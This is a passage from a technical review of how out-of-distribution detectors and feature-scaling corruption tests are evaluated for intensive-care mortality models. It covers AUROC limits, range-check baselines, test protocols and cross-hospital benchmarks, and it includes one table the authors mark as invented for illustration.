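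Most of these results concern absurd outcomes in the training data, but *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) studies absurd features. Its models predict counts, with an expected count proportional to $e^{x\beta}$ for a feature $x$ and a coefficient $\beta$. In linear regression, absurd features and absurd outcomes both produce a huge error, but in count regression their effects differ.

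Suppose one training record has an enormous $x$ and an ordinary positive count. Any coefficient other than zero would predict either an astronomical count or almost none. Pia and Vanhatalo prove that as $x$ grows, the posterior concentrates at $\beta = 0$, even with error distributions heavy-tailed enough to reject absurd counts. One bad record can therefore make the model ignore the feature in every prediction. If the count is zero, the record instead rules out every coefficient with the same sign as $x$.

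Their remedy is to mix in an explicit probability of corruption:

$$p(y \mid \beta, \theta) = (1 - \theta)\, f(y \mid x\beta) + \theta\, f(y \mid 0)$$

Here $f$ is the original count model, and the second term gives the prediction without the feature. Pia and Vanhatalo prove that this version rejects infinitely large features whatever the tail of the error distribution. In a simulation with five ordinary records and one increasingly extreme feature value, the feature's coefficient collapsed towards zero in the ordinary models but not in the modified one. They also examined a survey of polar bears in the Kara Sea, where one corrupted satellite image had a large effect on the results.

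This protects the coefficients during training but helps little when a new patient arrives with an absurd value. The model contains no distribution of the features, so it can detect a false feature only by comparing it with a known outcome. Until then, the probability of corruption stays at $\theta$, however absurd the value. A logistic model built the same way, with $\theta = 0.001$ and a 20% risk from the other features, would still predict death with a probability approaching 0.9992. To do better, the model needs a distribution of normal feature values.

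### Whether a classifier can answer the question

Li and colleagues make a similar point about OOD detection as a whole, arguing that classifiers trained only on familiar classes are being used to answer the wrong question. Output-based scores measure how uncertain the model is about which familiar label to assign, and distance-based scores measure how unusual the network's internal features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

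Their evidence comes mainly from images. They set the thresholds of several output-based scores so that classifiers accepted 95% of familiar pictures. At those thresholds, the classifiers also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar pictures, on average across 14 models. On photographs of striped textures, detection was close to chance.

Distances between the network's internal features failed for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. To estimate the best possible detection, they also trained a linear classifier on a network's features, using labelled familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than 5 percentage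 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might have reduced it.

A false heart rate is a different problem from an unfamiliar animal because the mortality model already uses heart rate. This is why distances inside the networks worked in the intensive-care benchmark. The criticism of output-based scores therefore applies to feature scaling better than the criticism of distances does.

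Li and colleagues also reject density models as a general solution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data detects the unfamiliar data with an AUROC of 0.86. A terrible model, centred infinitely far to the left, reaches 0.92 because it flags only high values.

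For feature scaling, however, the missing numerator is known. If a standard normal feature is multiplied by $\alpha$, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{scaled})}{p(x)} = \frac{x^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right) - \log\alpha$$

For any factor above 1, this rises with the distance from 0, so ranking records by distance is optimal. At factor 10, distance achieves an AUROC of 0.94, and no detector that uses only this feature can do better. For factors below 1, the bracket is negative and the best order reverses, so the objection applies again to shrunken values.

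Li and colleagues then ask whether detection is the right goal. A model that copes well with a change in image quality should give the same prediction before and after, so its predictions shouldn't reveal the change. Training a model to be cautious can make it cope less well. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. Similarly, a mortality model works correctly if a broken monitor doesn't affect its predictions, but detecting the fault then requires a separate score.

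Later work supports the criticism of confidence more strongly than it supports the broader claim. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one image network. They measured how well each detector separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, testing separately against the familiar pictures the network had classified correctly and those it had misclassified.

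| Score | AUROC against correctly classified pictures | AUROC against misclassified pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Confidence scores often flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar when the network misclassifies them. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, never does this, so a score computed inside a classifier can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem with confidence in networks trained on partly wrong labels. Low-confidence predictions made up 93.2% of the errors on familiar data, and their scores overlapped with those of unfamiliar inputs.

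*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the argument but attributes part of one benchmark's poor results to a simpler cause. The benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a class the model had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, which shows that a badly built test can produce a result far below chance.

### Patients the model had never seen

A hospital may care more about whether a prediction is right than about whether the patient is unfamiliar to the model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual evaluation of OOD detectors leaves out the monitored network's performance and assumes that the network does well on familiar inputs and badly on others.

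Meijerink and colleagues checked this assumption by training models on all patients except one group, then measuring how uncertain the models were about that group and how well they predicted its mortality. The groups included women, men, several ethnic groups, patients with particular diseases, and patients with elective or emergency admissions.

The ensembles were less uncertain about the unseen elective patients than about ordinary test patients, which counts as a failure of OOD detection. But they predicted deaths among the elective patients very well. They were more uncertain about unseen emergency patients and predicted those patients' outcomes relatively poorly. Most other groups had detection AUROCs close to 0.5, although the variational autoencoder scored above 0.5 for every group. Meijerink and colleagues conclude that ensembles tend to be uncertain where they generalise badly,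 and consider this probably the most important property.

The two main examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups differ greatly in size and risk. The 18,299 emergency or urgent stays had a mortality of 14.8%, while the 2,840 elective stays had a mortality of 3.4%. A model trained without emergency patients therefore had at most about 97 deaths in its training data, compared with about 2,700 for a model trained without elective patients. The shortage of data could explain both the poor predictions and the high uncertainty. The low uncertainty about elective patients could reflect their low risk.

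The result also doesn't extend to corrupted records, because the relations the model had learned from emergency patients don't hold for a false heart rate. They could still hold for elective patients, who were new to the model but whose measurements were real.

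## How to design a feature-scaling test

Whether the tester multiplies a feature before or after standardising it changes the size of the simulated fault, and can decide whether a model passes the test. In the running example, the mean heart rate in the training data is 85. A heart rate of 85 ends up 51 standard deviations too high if the tester multiplies it by 10 before standardising, but doesn't change if the tester standardises first, because the mean standardises to 0.

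For a patient with standardised value $z$, multiplying the raw value by $\alpha$ gives a new standardised value of

$$z' = \alpha z + (\alpha - 1)\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Multiplying after standardisation gives only the first term. The second term shifts every patient's value by the same amount. For heart rate, $\mu/\sigma$ is 5.7, so the shift at factor 10 is 51, far larger than the differences between patients. For a feature with a mean near zero, such as base excess (a measure of the blood's acid balance), the shift is small, so it hardly matters whether the multiplication comes before or after standardisation.

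The table compares AUROCs for distance from the mean and for the uncertainty of the one-feature classifier whose logit is $-2 + 0.5z$. Clean heart rates follow a normal distribution.

| Factor | Distance, standardised values multiplied | Distance, raw values multiplied | Classifier, standardised values multiplied | Classifier, raw values multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
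| 10 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Multiplying standardised values by 10 leaves about a quarter of patients within the usual range of −3 to 3. Multiplying raw values by 10 before standardising leaves almost nobody in that range. For heart rate, a patient would need a true rate between 4 and 13 beats per minute to stay in it.

Detection can get worse as the scaling factor increases. Doubling the raw heart rate moves most patients close to the classifier's boundary between survival and death, where the model is uncertain, so its uncertainty is a fairly good signal of the fault. Multiplying by 10 moves them far past the boundary, where the model is confident. A tester who tried only doubling would conclude that the model's uncertainty can be trusted.

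Published tests are hard to compare for this reason. The documentation of Pacmed Labs' *ehr ood detection*, the code behind the two 2020 studies, names the script that scales random features but doesn't specify whether it does so before or after standardisation. In the later intensive-care benchmark, the local outlier factor's AUROC on eICU rose gradually between factors 10 and 1,000. This is weak evidence that the values were standardised first, because multiplying raw vital signs by 10 would already have put most of them far out of range. However, features with means near zero would show the same gradual rise in either order.

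Real faults act on raw values, so a safety test should multiply the raw values by the scaling factor and then standardise them with the training mean and standard deviation. Also running a clearly labelled version that scales the values after standardisation makes the results easier to compare with earlier results.

### Rows that multiplication leaves unchanged

Suppose a share $q$ of the rows has a value of exactly zero in the chosen feature. Their "corrupted" copies are identical to the originals, but the test still counts them as OOD. At best, a detector ranks every altered row above every clean one. If the unchanged rows score like typical clean rows, each of them beats a random clean row half the time, so the best AUROC is

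$$(1 - q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

By the same argument, the worst possible AUROC is $q/2$. With 20% of rows unchanged, the results can only range from 0.10 to 0.90.

The ceiling depends on the assumption about typical scores. A detector that scored a value of exactly zero as slightly abnormal could rank the unchanged rows above all the other clean rows and reach $1 - q^2/2$, or 0.98 in this example. A detector that uses hundreds of features would rarely do this, because a zero in one of them hardly affects its score.

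Zeros of this kind were probably common in the 2020 tests. Ulmer and colleagues filled gaps in the records with the training mean, which standardisation turns into 0. Some of their features cover only the first 10% of a 48-hour stay, about five hours, and many patients presumably had no blood pH measurement in that time.

Unchanged values could also explain why the best detectors in the later benchmark level off near 0.90. Missing data are a less likely cause there, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with gaps in the features they used. Constant features are another candidate. One of the six statistics they computed for each vital sign was the number of measurements. If their software first converted each record to one value per hour, every patient would have the same count. Standardisation would turn it into 0 for everyone, and the AUROC for that feature would be exactly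 0.5 for any detector. With a sixth of the features constant, the best possible average would be

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.917$$

In the eICU results at factor 1,000, averages range from 9.1%, for the GRAM score on the ResNet, to 91.5%. The lowest is close to the corresponding floor of 8.3%. The range on MIMIC-IV is narrower, from 17.2% to 86.9%. If 86.9% were a ceiling, about 26% of values would have to be unchanged, and constant counts alone can't account for that.

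The match on eICU may be a coincidence. One line of code can check this by counting the rows that the corruption leaves unchanged. Testers should report the share of unchanged rows for every feature and also compute the AUROC on the altered rows alone.

### Faults other than large multiplications

The test should include factors below 1 because they can make a standardised value look more typical, so distance-based scores fail to detect the corruption. On raw heart rates, they also produce readings that are too low, which large factors never do.

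A sign error is harder to detect than its size suggests. If a standardised feature is symmetric around zero, reversing every sign leaves its distribution unchanged, so a detector that uses only this feature has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that accounts for correlations can do better. In the earlier example, where heart rate and breathing rate had a correlation of 0.6, reversing the sign of the patient's standardised heart rate raises the Mahalanobis distance from 1.01 to 1.70. The fault is trivial to catch in a raw heart rate, since −80 beats a minute is impossible.

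Some faults add instead of multiplying. A badly calibrated sensor may read too high by the same amount for every patient, which moves average values as far as any others and leaves no unchanged rows. If the shift is $\delta$ standard deviations, the AUROC of the distance from the mean is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

This gives 0.64 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.97 for a shift of three. Storing a Fahrenheit temperature in a Celsius field both scales and shifts the value, since 37 °C becomes 1.8 × 37 + 32 = 98.6.

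Because a fault in one monitor usually affects several features, the tester should corrupt the original measurements and recompute every statistic that depends on them. Scaling all the features in a record is a different test and generally an easier one for distance-based detectors, so a detector that does well on it may still miss a single corrupted feature. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) found in *MACRODATA* that the most widely used benchmark for outliers in tables mostly contains records that stand out across many features at once. Nearest-neighbour distance, a classical method, ranked second on that benchmark, behind a much newer detector.

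For categorical features, replacing the category with a wrong or unknown one is a more realistic corruption than multiplication. Software often stores a category as a column of zeros and ones, and no realistic fault turns a 1 into a 10. Multiplication would also leave most rows unchanged. If 5% of patients have a diagnosis, 95% of the raw values are zero, so the highest possible AUROC is about 0.53. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, advise developers to also consider the proportion of categorical features when choosing a detector, because many density models suit only continuous data.

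A typing error affects one record, whereas the usual test corrupts the whole column. If the software scores each record independently, the AUROC can be the same in both cases. But if it standardises each batch with the batch's own statistics, a factor shared by all the rows can cancel out, and the software may detect only the single-row fault. A tester should therefore corrupt the whole column in one test and place individual corrupted records in otherwise clean batches in another.

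### Which factors to use

The scaling factors should come from documented faults that could affect the feature, and should include the inverse of each factor. For body weight, they should include 2.2 and 1/2.2, because pounds and kilograms can be confused. Factors of 10 and 100 suit almost any typed value, because a decimal point can be misplaced. For heart rate, they should include 2, because a heart monitor may count each beat twice.

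Scaling a feature by 1,000 or 10,000 is useful for showing where a model's confidence settles, even if no known fault is that large. These factors are poor for comparing detectors, because several may score close to perfect. Ding and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmark tables in which most methods exceed an AUROC of 0.90. Smaller factors usually separate the methods better.

Testers should include a factor of 1 as a control. If the scores are deterministic, any AUROC other than 0.5 means something besides the corruption differs between the two copies. For example, the software may have processed them with different statistics.

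### Scaling drift, a test with the opposite aim

Wang and Li (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate*, use a similar corruption for a different purpose: to test the robustness of a system that combines the scores of several anomaly detectors. The system looks for rare cases such as fraudulent payments and network intrusions, and gives some detectors more weight than others when they disagree. Wang and Li corrupt the test data in four ways: adding noise, deleting values, swapping categories, and multiplying selected numerical features by a drift factor, which they call "scaling drift".

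A drift test corrupts the data and measures how much worse the system becomes at finding the original anomalies as the corruption gets more severe. A fraudulent payment still counts as an anomaly after the drift and an ordinary one still counts as normal, whereas a feature-scaling test would count both as OOD because the tester altered them.

The two tests can therefore reward opposite behaviour. If drift affected every row, a detector that flagged them all would get a perfect result in a feature-scaling test. It would be useless in Wang and Li's test because it could not separate fraud from ordinary payments. Good performance under scaling drift is evidence that predictions are stable, but it doesn't show that the system would detect the drift.

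The system reduces the weight of a detector that confidently disagrees with the weighted average, so if only one detector responded to an absurd value, it could lose influence and its warning might be suppressed. Wang and Li partly guard against this by also comparing which features each detector relied on, but a lone correct detector may disagree with the others about the features too.

### What to report besides the average AUROC

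A test report should give the AUROC for each feature, or at least the worst AUROCs and the share of features below 0.5, because an average over features can hide opposite results.

AUROC is also a poor guide to how a detector performs at the threshold a hospital would use. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) illustrate this with ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence. They set one threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images and applied it to three collections of unfamiliar images.

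| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.9% | 50.9% |

The detector missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of almost 90%. Wang and Li's results show a similar gap between the measures. Averaged over their data sets, their system's AUROC was 0.936, only slightly higher than the 0.905 of a conventional combination of models. With false alarms limited to 1%, their system found 64.7% of the anomalies, compared with 49.8% for the conventional combination.

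The threshold should come from clean records or from a separate set of faults, never from the faults in the final test. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using the same threshold for every kind of OOD data and reporting both false alarms and misses. They also propose a measure that rewards a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar data. It requires scores between 0 and 1 and depends on how they are scaled, so it is awkward to use with distances that have no upper limit.

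Papers disagree about which class counts as positive, and this changes the meaning of a common measure, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. Suppose scaling leaves 20% of the corrupted copies unchanged, and the detector is otherwise perfect. If out-of-distribution is the positive class, the detector must flag 95% of the copies, including three quarters of the unchanged ones, so it also flags about 75% of clean records. If in-distribution is the positive class, the detector accepts 95% of clean records and the same share of the unchanged copies, which make up 19% of all the copies, so the false-positive rate is 19%.

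False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faults while wrongly flagging 5% of clean records. Then only about one alarm in 54 is real. The usual test doesn't show this because it contains equal numbers of clean and corrupted records.

The test should also report a separate false-alarm rate for clean patients who died. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model may flag a rare class as unfamiliar because the training data contained few examples of it. About one patient in eight died in the hospital data sets. A detector that flagged mainly these patients would be least useful for the sickest.

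Two further measures concern the monitored model. One is its absolute confidence before and after the corruption, such as the median and the share of predictions above 0.99. The other is the share of predictions that change. An AUROC of 0.5 is harmless if the model ignores the feature and its predictions stay the same, but dangerous if half of them change.

The tester also knows which feature is corrupt, so they can check whether that feature caused the detector to flag the sample. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a score. For an autoencoder, it may be enough to find the feature with the largest reconstruction error. In their tests, autoencoders and probabilistic PCA were almost 30 times faster than the other detectors, both at scoring a patient and at producing these explanations.

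### The range check as a baseline

Before crediting a detector with catching a heart rate of 800, a tester should see whether a simple range check catches it too. The check flags a record if any raw value falls outside fixed limits, such as 20 to 300 beats a minute.

Limits learned from training data can flag too many clean records when there are many features. Suppose a hospital flags any value in the top or bottom 0.1% of the training data. With 588 independent features, it would flag 69% of clean records, since any of a record's 588 values could fall outside its limits. Using the lowest and highest training values as the limits causes fewer false alarms. With $n$ training records, a new clean value falls outside these limits with probability $2/(n+1)$. For 20,000 training records and 588 independent features, they would flag about 5.7% of clean records. Real features are correlated, so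 the actual figure would probably be lower.

A version that produces a score uses the largest $|z|$ in the record. It can outperform more sophisticated methods at this task. Suppose again that the 588 features are independent and normally distributed, and a tester multiplies one standardised feature by 10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the largest $|z|$ detects 71% of the corrupted records. Mahalanobis distance, which also includes the ordinary variation of the other features, detects 48%.

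The baseline can't detect an error that stays within the limits, so a learned detector has to catch some of those errors to be worth adding.

### A worked protocol

A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model, the standardisation and the alarm threshold using training data and a separate set of clean records.
2. List the features each device or data source supplies, and the faults that could affect them.
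3. Apply each fault to the raw measurements of the clean test patients, recompute all the affected features and standardise them with the training statistics. Include a factor of 1 as a control.
4. Record the share of unchanged rows for each feature.
5. Score the clean and corrupted records with the model's uncertainty, any separate detector and the range check.
6. Report the measures above for each feature and fault, followed by the averages.
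7. Repeat with models trained from different random starting points. To estimate the margin of error, resample patients and keep each clean record together with its corrupted copy.
8. Corrupt a few individual records in clean batches, and repeat the main test on standardised values for comparison with published results.

The following results are invented. They come from calculations for the one-feature classifier, with normally distributed heart rates and range limits of 20 and 300. "False alarms" is the share of clean records flagged when the uncertainty threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the corrupted ones.

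| Fault | AUROC of uncertainty | False alarms | Median confidence | Predictions changed | Caught by range check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (factor 1) | 0.50 | 95% | 0.88 | 0% | 0% |
| Raw value + 45 | 0.98 | 9% | 0.63 | 16% | 0% |
| Raw value × 2 | 0.85 | 83% | 0.72 | 80% | 0% |
| Raw value × 10 | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Raw value × 0.1 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 0% | 100% |
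| Standardised value × 10 | 0.29 | 100% | 0.97 | 34% | 41% |

Doubling is the most worrying fault in the table, despite its AUROC of 0.85. It changes four predictions in five, and the range check catches none of the doubled records. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier's uncertainty would catch only 61% of them. The two faults with an AUROC of zero are easier to manage because the range check catches both, and the tenfold reduction doesn't change any predictions.

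The last row describes the same classifier and also has a factor of 10, but a hospital could not learn from its AUROC of 0.29 what happens when a monitor adds a zero to a reading.

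## What a pass or a failure says about safety

Suppose a mortality model has failed a feature-scaling test because its confidence rises when a monitor adds a zero to the heart rate. The argument from this result to a conclusion about safety goes as follows:

1. A false value can spoil a prediction.
2. Something should flag the record before anyone acts on that prediction.
3. The model's confidence makes many of these records look safer than clean ones.
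4. Confidence alone is therefore not an adequate safeguard.

The first premise is only that a false value *can* do harm, because a model that ignores heart rate will give the same prediction whatever the monitor reports. A false value can also distort the predicted risk without changing the predicted outcome. In the worked test, dividing heart rates by ten changed no predicted outcomes, but it cut a typical patient's predicted risk of death from 12% to about 1%. Meijerink and colleagues point out that hospitals often use the risk itself, for example to sort patients into high, medium and low risk. A false value could put a patient in the wrong group.

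The harm from misleading confidence depends on how the hospital uses the confidence scores. Suppose doctors review the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, which is about the largest share that Meijerink and colleagues think anyone would want to set aside. With the one-feature classifier from the worked test, the doctors would see a fifth of the clean records and almost none of those with an added zero. Picking records at random would catch more of the faulty ones. But if the fault doubled heart rates instead, the doctors would see 76% of the faulty records under the same rule.

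So the third premise is true for some faults and false for others. It also depends on the model, since the transformer in the intensive-care benchmark became less confident as values grew. But the conclusion would hold even if confidence were slightly better than chance at detecting faults, because an AUROC of 0.6 would still make it a poor safeguard.

### Could preprocessing catch the bad values?

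Meijerink and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the second premise. They suggest that overconfidence about abnormal values might not be a problem, because a hospital could arguably deal with such values in preprocessing. A range check would be enough to catch a heart rate of 800.

This is a good reason not to demand that confidence do the job. But it doesn't refute the conclusion, because it relies on a second safeguard. That safeguard then has to work, and a simple range check on incoming readings misses several kinds of fault:

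- A heart rate doubled from 80 to 160 is wrong but plausible.
- If a later script converts units incorrectly, the error appears after the check has run.
- A monitor frozen at 85 produces only permitted readings. The fault shows up in a derived feature, the standard deviation over 48 hours, which would be zero.
- Some combinations are impossible although each value is permitted. The variables that Ulmer and colleagues used include the total score on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, and the three scores that add up to it. A total of 15 with parts that add up to 9 must be wrong.

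More rules could catch the last two faults, but somebody has to think of them in advance. A doubled heart rate may be impossible to catch with any rule, because some patients really have heart rates of 160 beats per minute.

Many of the errors in stored hospital records fall into these gaps. Most of the faulty heights in Southampton, for example, were found by comparing them with an earlier measurement of the same child. But studies of stored records don't measure how often a check in a working system stops a false value from reaching a model.

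Preprocessing can also hide a fault. If a range check deletes the false 800 and the software then fills the gap with the training mean of 85, the model receives an ordinary heart rate and no later detector can find the fault. The prediction may still be reasonable, but the clinician should know that one of the values behind it was not measured.

### Failures without artificial corruption

Confidence can also fail on unaltered data. In a test they call far-OOD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained networks on one of two intensive-care databases and checked whether the networks could detect patients from the other as out-of-distribution. The networks used only variables found in both databases. The table gives AUROCs as percentages.

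| Training data | New patients | MLP, confidence | ResNet, confidence | Transformer, confidence | MLP, Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 13.4 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 98.9 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 51.2 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 84.3 |

The 13.4% is even lower than the 21.8% the MLP scored on MIMIC-IV when the researchers multiplied a feature by 1,000. The 13.4% is an average over five runs with a spread of about 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be the result of one unusual training run.

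Some of this extra confidence was justified. Only 6.8% of the eICU patients died, compared with 12.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients, and a good model should be more confident about patients at lower risk. Suppose the databases differed only in their shares of deaths, $p$ in the training data and $q$ in the new data, and that confidence simply falls as predicted risk rises. If the model predicts death with an AUROC of $A$, its confidence would then recognise the new patients with

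$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} - (p - q)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With the MLP's $A$ of about 0.76, this gives 0.485. The difference in mortality therefore explains very little of the result.

Differences in recording and preprocessing could explain much more. *MIMIC-III and eICU-CRD*, a ready-made feature set for eICU and the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, uses 10 source tables for one database and 18 for the other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also cleaned their two databases with different software. Their eICU blood pressures were measured through a catheter in an artery, while they list the MIMIC-IV ones simply as "blood pressure". One of their six statistics was the number of measurements, which can depend on a hospital's equipment and habits as well as on the patient's health.

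Such differences can have the same effect as feature scaling. Suppose one database stores a heart rate every hour and averages 48 readings per patient, with a standard deviation of 5. The other stores one every five minutes and averages 576, with a standard deviation of 150 because its many hospitals differ. For a model trained on the first database, a typical patient from the second has a reading count 106 standard deviations above the mean, although no reading is wrong. For a model trained on the second, a typical patient from the first has a count only 3.5 standard deviations below the mean.

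This could also explain why models trained on eICU did better. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit the diversity of eICU, which covers many hospitals. But diversity didn't help when they multiplied features by 1,000, and the eICU-trained MLP scored 14.2%. Diversity may help only by widening the range of values that counts as normal. A cleaner test would hold out individual hospitals within eICU, so that the same software prepared all the data.

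When a hospital installs a model from elsewhere, patients and recording habits change together, so it hardly matters to the hospital which of them makes the data unfamiliar. It does matter for interpreting a detector's success, because a detector that recognises another hospital's recording system may be unable to recognise an unfamiliar kind of patient.

### Were the predictions wrong?

The benchmark's mortality results cover only patients from the database a model was trained on, so the 13.4% doesn't show that the confident predictions were bad. In a similar experiment, Ulmer and colleagues found that a network trained on either MIMIC-III or eICU predicted deaths in the other well, with an AUROC of 0.87, even though the two sets of patients hardly overlapped when plotted together.

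That is slightly better than the 0.84 to 0.85 the networks achieved on familiar patients. The anchored ensemble trained on eICU improved even more, from 0.83 on its own data to 0.91 on MIMIC-III. Models rarely do better on another hospital's patients, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Still, they are evidence that a model can remain useful on data that looks completely unfamiliar.

Ulmer and colleagues also left groups of patients out of training, as Meijerink and colleagues had done. The models flagged only one group as unfamiliar, the newborns in MIMIC-III. A warning was needed for this group because seven of the eight classifiers predicted newborn deaths with an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.47, which means they tended to give babies who died a lower risk than babies who survived.

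Most of the models predicted deaths among emergency patients in MIMIC-III with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, but their uncertainty scores were barely better than chance for detecting that these patients were out-of-distribution. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a hospital might treat several such patients before anyone noticed that the model had got worse.

This is the closest these studies come to a dangerous failure on real data, but it may be specific to one experiment, because leaving out the emergency patients removed most of the training data. In eICU, Ulmer and colleagues' emergency group was under 3% of the size of the training set, and predictions for it reached about 0.82. Meijerink and colleagues' ensembles did become more uncertain about emergency patients in MIMIC-III. The results may differ because Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training, which changes which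 patients a model is confident about.

### Passing on obvious cases and failing on subtle ones

The benchmark's results contradict two inferences a developer might draw when a detector catches scaled features: that it recognises unfamiliar inputs, and that any prediction it lets through is therefore safe. Besides comparing whole databases, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained detectors on one group of patients within a database and tested them on the rest, a setup they call near-OOD. The table again gives AUROCs as percentages.

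| Training patients | New patients | Autoencoder | Normalising flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| eICU, white | eICU, other ethnicities | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, younger | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8 | 87.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiac vascular unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 79.4 | 31.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, younger | 56.8 | 51.6 |

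The autoencoder scored 90.0% on eICU features multiplied by 1,000 but did no better than chance at distinguishing age groups. At a threshold that classified 95% of one age group correctly, it misclassified 94.3% of the other. The normalising flow was perfect in one test and well below chance in another, so a density model can also classify unfamiliar patients as ordinary.

The age test is hard because the benchmark removes age from the data (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*). The detector has to recognise younger patients from measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate, which overlap heavily between age groups. This may be impossible for any detector. A tester can check by training an ordinary classifier on labelled examples from both groups. If the classifier can't separate them either, the measurements probably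 contain too little information.

A hospital's software normally has access to the patient's age. If a developer trained a model only on patients over 70, a one-line eligibility rule would reliably flag a 45-year-old. This failure is therefore easy to work around, as is the one with the heart rate of 800. Learned detectors have to find differences that no column records, such as an undiagnosed disease.

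Failing to flag an unfamiliar group does no harm if the model's predictions for that group remain good. When Ulmer and colleagues left Black patients out of training, most models still predicted those patients' deaths with an AUROC of about 0.85 in MIMIC-III and 0.84 in eICU, roughly the same as for patients in general. Flagging these patients would have denied them a working model because of their ethnicity. However, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the predicted risks could still be too high or too low for the whole group.

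Researchers disagree about which result counts as a pass. In the benchmark, a detector scores better when it flags patients from another database. Wu and colleagues want a detector to reject only unknown classes and to accept data from new sources, whose ordinary rows often cause false alarms. Mortality prediction has no unknown classes, so by their standard a detector that flags every patient from a new hospital has failed. The choice between these standards should depend on whether the model's predictions remain reliable at the new hospital.

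Averages over several tests can hide these differences. Canevaro and colleagues propose a detector that compares a trained network with an untrained copy, and judge it mainly by its average AUROC over near and far data. An average like this can rise because a detector gets better at finding enormous values, even if it still can't recognise unfamiliar patients.

Near-OOD tests can also be too easy. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that the usual near- and far-OOD image tests give insufficient safety guarantees when familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap heavily. Its example is a set of facial expressions, where the same face can appear in both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a new disease with the same vital signs as a common one but a different outcome.

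### Choosing tests for a particular hospital

Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend testing detectors on groups that the hospital could really encounter. They list three types:

- patients outside fixed entry criteria, such as age;
- patients who don't qualify at the moment but may do later, for example because they are still on a ventilator;
- patients with a new or rare disease.

A tester can often build these groups from patients the developers had already excluded. If there are too few such patients, the tester can leave a group out of the training data instead.

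They applied these guidelines at an intensive-care unit in Amsterdam. The hospital's model predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, so it makes sense only for patients who are nearly ready to leave. The normalising flow was almost perfect at flagging patients who were still four or five days from discharge as out-of-distribution. It also flagged patients on certain heart and blood-pressure drugs, with an AUROC of up to 0.97 or 0.98.

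For patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, the flow scored above 0.90, while the autoencoders and probabilistic PCA scored above 0.70. These scores may not reflect detection of a new disease, because the flow did about equally well on patients who were only suspected of having it. The data on both groups came from a separate national collection, so differences in recording may have raised the scores here too.

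Most detectors also flagged patients on ventilators. Zadorozhny and colleagues say that no feature directly indicated ventilation, but their features include the volume of each breath and the concentration of oxygen supplied, which are closely tied to ventilation.

The flow was one of the two best detectors in Amsterdam, but it scored 31.8% on hospital units in MIMIC-IV. A hospital therefore can't choose a detector based on another hospital's results. Zadorozhny and colleagues name corrupted features and patients from other hospitals as further tests, but don't say how to combine the results to choose a detector.

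### Separate checks and what a flag should trigger

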